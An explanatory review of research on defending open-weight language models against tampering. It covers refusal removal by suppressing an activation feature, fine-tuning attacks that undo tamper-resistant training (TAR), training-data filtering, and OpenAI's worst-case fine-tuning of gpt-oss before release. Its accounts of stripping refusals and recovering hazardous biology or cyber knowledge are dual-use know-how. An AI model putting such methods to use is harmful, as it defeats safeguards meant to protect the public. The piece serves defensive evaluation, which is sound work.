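An attacker who has the weights may not need further training to stop a model from refusing. Refusals depend heavily on a narrow feature of the model's internal activations, which the attacker can suppress. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that suppressing this feature raised the attack success rate against an 8-billion-weight Llama model from 13% to 85% on one set of harmful requests. They tried up to 96 versions of the edit on each request and counted a success if any of them worked, so a single version would succeed less often.

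The model in that experiment already had the harmful knowledge, and the edit only stopped it from refusing. A developer can try to make such knowledge harder to recover, or can avoid training the model on it.

### Training against later tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the knowledge harder to bring back. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), applies the idea of adversarial training to a model's weights instead of its inputs. The developer starts with a model already trained to do badly on a dangerous subject, and then:

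1. makes a copy and trains it for 64 steps, as an attacker would, to recover the knowledge;
2. measures how much the copy has recovered;
3. adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less, while preserving the model's other abilities;
4. repeats this 750 times, using attacks with different training data.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that give

min_θ λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

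attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the attacks. L_TR is low if the attacked model still lacks the dangerous knowledge, and L_retain is low if the unattacked model still does well at everything else. The two λs weight these goals.

The choice of L_TR made a large difference. When the researchers rewarded errors by the attacked copy, the errors became very large for the first few steps of an attack and then disappeared. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty, which kept the copy's predictions spread across many possible next words throughout the attack.

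The third step also needs a shortcut, because it is hard to calculate how a change to the original weights would affect the copy 64 attack steps later. TAR calculates the gradient at the copy's weights and applies it to the original, as if the attack had only added a fixed amount to each weight. BPDA, the method for attacking image classifiers with missing gradients, similarly passes the gradient unchanged through operations that are hard to differentiate.

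Adversarial training for images assumes that the attacker can't change any pixel by more than ε. Someone with a copy of a model can change its weights as much as they like, so Tamirisa and colleagues limited the attacker's computing power instead, usually to 500 training steps.

The tests of TAR used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and multiple-choice questions about weapons-related facts that are not dangerous in themselves. Random guessing would get 25% of them right. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method for suppressing knowledge, and averages the results over 24 to 26 attacks.

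| Subject | No defence | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | General knowledge without TAR | General knowledge with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR kept accuracy on the dangerous subjects close to guessing, but accuracy on general knowledge fell by about 11 percentage points on average. TAR helped less with refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 64% of the time against the TAR model and 73% against the ordinary one. The researchers also acknowledged that TAR protected unevenly against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a common kind of further training that needs little compute and adjusts only a small number of weights.

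### Why a second evaluation found less protection

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the biosecurity tests on the weights that TAR's developers had released. Small changes to the tests gave very different results:

- Qi and colleagues ran each of three attacks five times with the developers' own code, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices in training. Every attack reached more than 60% accuracy at least once. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45%.
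- Attacks succeeded more consistently with a widely used training library than with the developers' own code.
- A slightly different training schedule turned an unreliable attack into a reliable one.
- On an earlier version of the TAR model, accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45% without any further training. Qi and colleagues had only put the questions in Llama's normal chat format and marked the full written answers. A later version fixed this, but it was also too cautious about harmless biology questions.

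TAR seems to work largely by making the start of an attack unstable. Qi and colleagues found extremely large gradients in the first few steps, which could damage the model so badly that the attack never recovered. After those steps, TAR did little to stop an attack. Getting past them was probably partly luck, which would explain why repeated runs gave such different results. Some of the image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 also relied on exploding gradients.

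Further training on text unrelated to weapons largely restored the model's accuracy on the biosecurity questions. That text couldn't have taught the model the answers, so the knowledge was still in the model.

Averaging results across attacks also made TAR look stronger. Qi and colleagues examined a version of the TAR paper with 28 attacks. Twenty of them used the same kind of training on the same data with different settings. Only two used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and both got past the defence. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 27% and the other two raised it to 65%, the average would still be below 30%, but an attacker would choose one of the two that work.

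Qi and colleagues recommend making narrower claims, like the ratings for burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover longer attacks or other tools.

In 2026 tests by Hossain and colleagues, none of the seven defences they applied themselves withstood the full set of attacks. TAR helped slightly on one of the three models they applied it to and made no difference on the other two. The released TAR model reduced the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but it scored only 18% on their general knowledge test, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format.

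Some defences did better against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences may be useful against accidental damage or an attacker who makes little effort.

TAR also gave some protection against the activation edits that Kuo and colleagues tested, although it wasn't designed to. On one set of requests, the edits succeeded 85% of the time against the ordinary model, 26% against TAR, and 73% against SEAM, a defence meant to ruin the model if anyone trains it on harmful data. On a second set, the paper gives both 33% and 77% for what it describes as the same attack on TAR, so TAR's advantage there is unclear. Kuo and colleagues reduced the success of these attacks by 10% to 20% by including activation edits in the defensive training.

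### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, took the other approach and removed text about dangerous biology before training began. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their filter has two stages, much like the cascade that Anthropic built to screen conversations:

1. A simple word search looks for terms common in papers on dangerous biology. About 91% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data.
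2. A small language model reads the remaining documents and removes those it judges to be about dangerous biology.

The second stage used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this stage and removed every document the word search had flagged, which was about 8% of the main training data. They found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

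**The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subjects.** Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on harmless text had brought the knowledge back with TAR, but it didn't with the filtered models because they had never learned it.

An attacker therefore has to supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' own attack took only 17 hours on two AI processors, and they concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get. The biology papers they used came from a project that had cost more than $200,000 and had deliberately chosen fairly harmless material.

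Filtering doesn't help if the attacker puts the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary with each question. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activations when it processes harmful text, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who trained the model further and also supplied the summaries.

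This failure may matter less when the information is easy to find, because someone who can find a paper to give the model can also read it, so the model may add little. The failure matters more if the model can combine many papers or explain them to someone who couldn't have understood them alone.

Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. Two earlier projects filtered out toxic and other harmful text, and their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to obey. If they are right, filtering would probably do little against computer crime, which draws on many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

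Their models were also small, had no chat training and answered only multiple-choice questions. The evidence from a more capable model is less favourable to filtering. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data for its open-weight model gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. On biology, gpt-oss still did about as well as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. But gpt-oss could still learn from the remaining half of those datasets, so this is weak evidence against stricter filtering.

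In November 2026, Tse and colleagues still called filtering one of the most durable defences available. They add that researchers don't yet know which training texts produce which abilities. A more capable model might also work out some of the missing facts from the general biology it has learned.

### Testing the worst case before release

If an attacker can remove a model's refusals, testing those refusals is a poor way to find out what people will be able to do with the model once it is released. OpenAI therefore ran its own attacks on gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch.

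They first trained the model until it refused almost no unsafe requests, with little effect on its other abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and computer attacks, using specialist training data and access to tools such as a web browser. Two comparisons informed the decision to release it:

- **With o3, a stronger OpenAI model that was not open-weight.** OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The altered gpt-oss did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three. It also did worse on the tests of computer attacks. Neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.
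- **With open-weight models that people could already download.** The altered gpt-oss was generally the best at biology, though often by a small margin. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing it might add slightly to biological risk.

OpenAI hadn't given the other open-weight models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. But a real attacker might find better data or methods than OpenAI did, so the tests don't set an upper limit on what the model could do.

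Such testing doesn't seem to have been common at the time. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports no sign in public disclosures that the leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing what their models could do with the safeguards removed.

Tse and colleagues' framework would require such tests before release. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Under the framework, developers should simulate tampering, compare the results with what is already available, and test again after any major change to the model. They can release a model in full if its altered versions would still pose an acceptable risk. They should limit access to riskier models or release them in stages, and should not release a model that crosses a red line.

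Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested it first, then other users got access through Z.AI's own service, and Z.AI published the weights once the safety tests were complete. During the first two stages, Z.AI could still have added filters, banned users or withdrawn the model.

### Who argues for open release, and who worries about it

Tse and colleagues argue that open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims and let safety researchers study how a model works inside. Organisations can also adapt a model to defend their own computers without sending private data to another company. Open weights also leave fewer decisions about AI to a handful of companies.

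Qi and colleagues call open-weight models critical to developing safe language models, even though their work shows that the safeguards hold up poorly. They could find the weaknesses in TAR because its developers had published the weights. Hossain and colleagues likewise needed downloadable models to compare defences under the same attacks. A company that only lets outsiders send queries would have to run such tests itself or give researchers special access.

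The main worry about releasing a model's weights is that the developer can't undo the release or see how people use the model. Hossain and colleagues think this is becoming more urgent because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones whose developers have warned of dangerous abilities. Tamirisa and colleagues say a developer may be legally liable if criminals can easily adapt its model to cause serious harm.

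These researchers don't call for an end to open release. It is harder to decide which models are too dangerous to release, and the answer depends largely on whether the developer considers the added risk or the total. If an equally capable model is already available, withholding another one achieves little. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each model is only slightly more capable than the one before. Tse and colleagues want a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, and would adjust it to how well society can protect itself, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Such protections would still work against someone who had removed every safeguard from the model.
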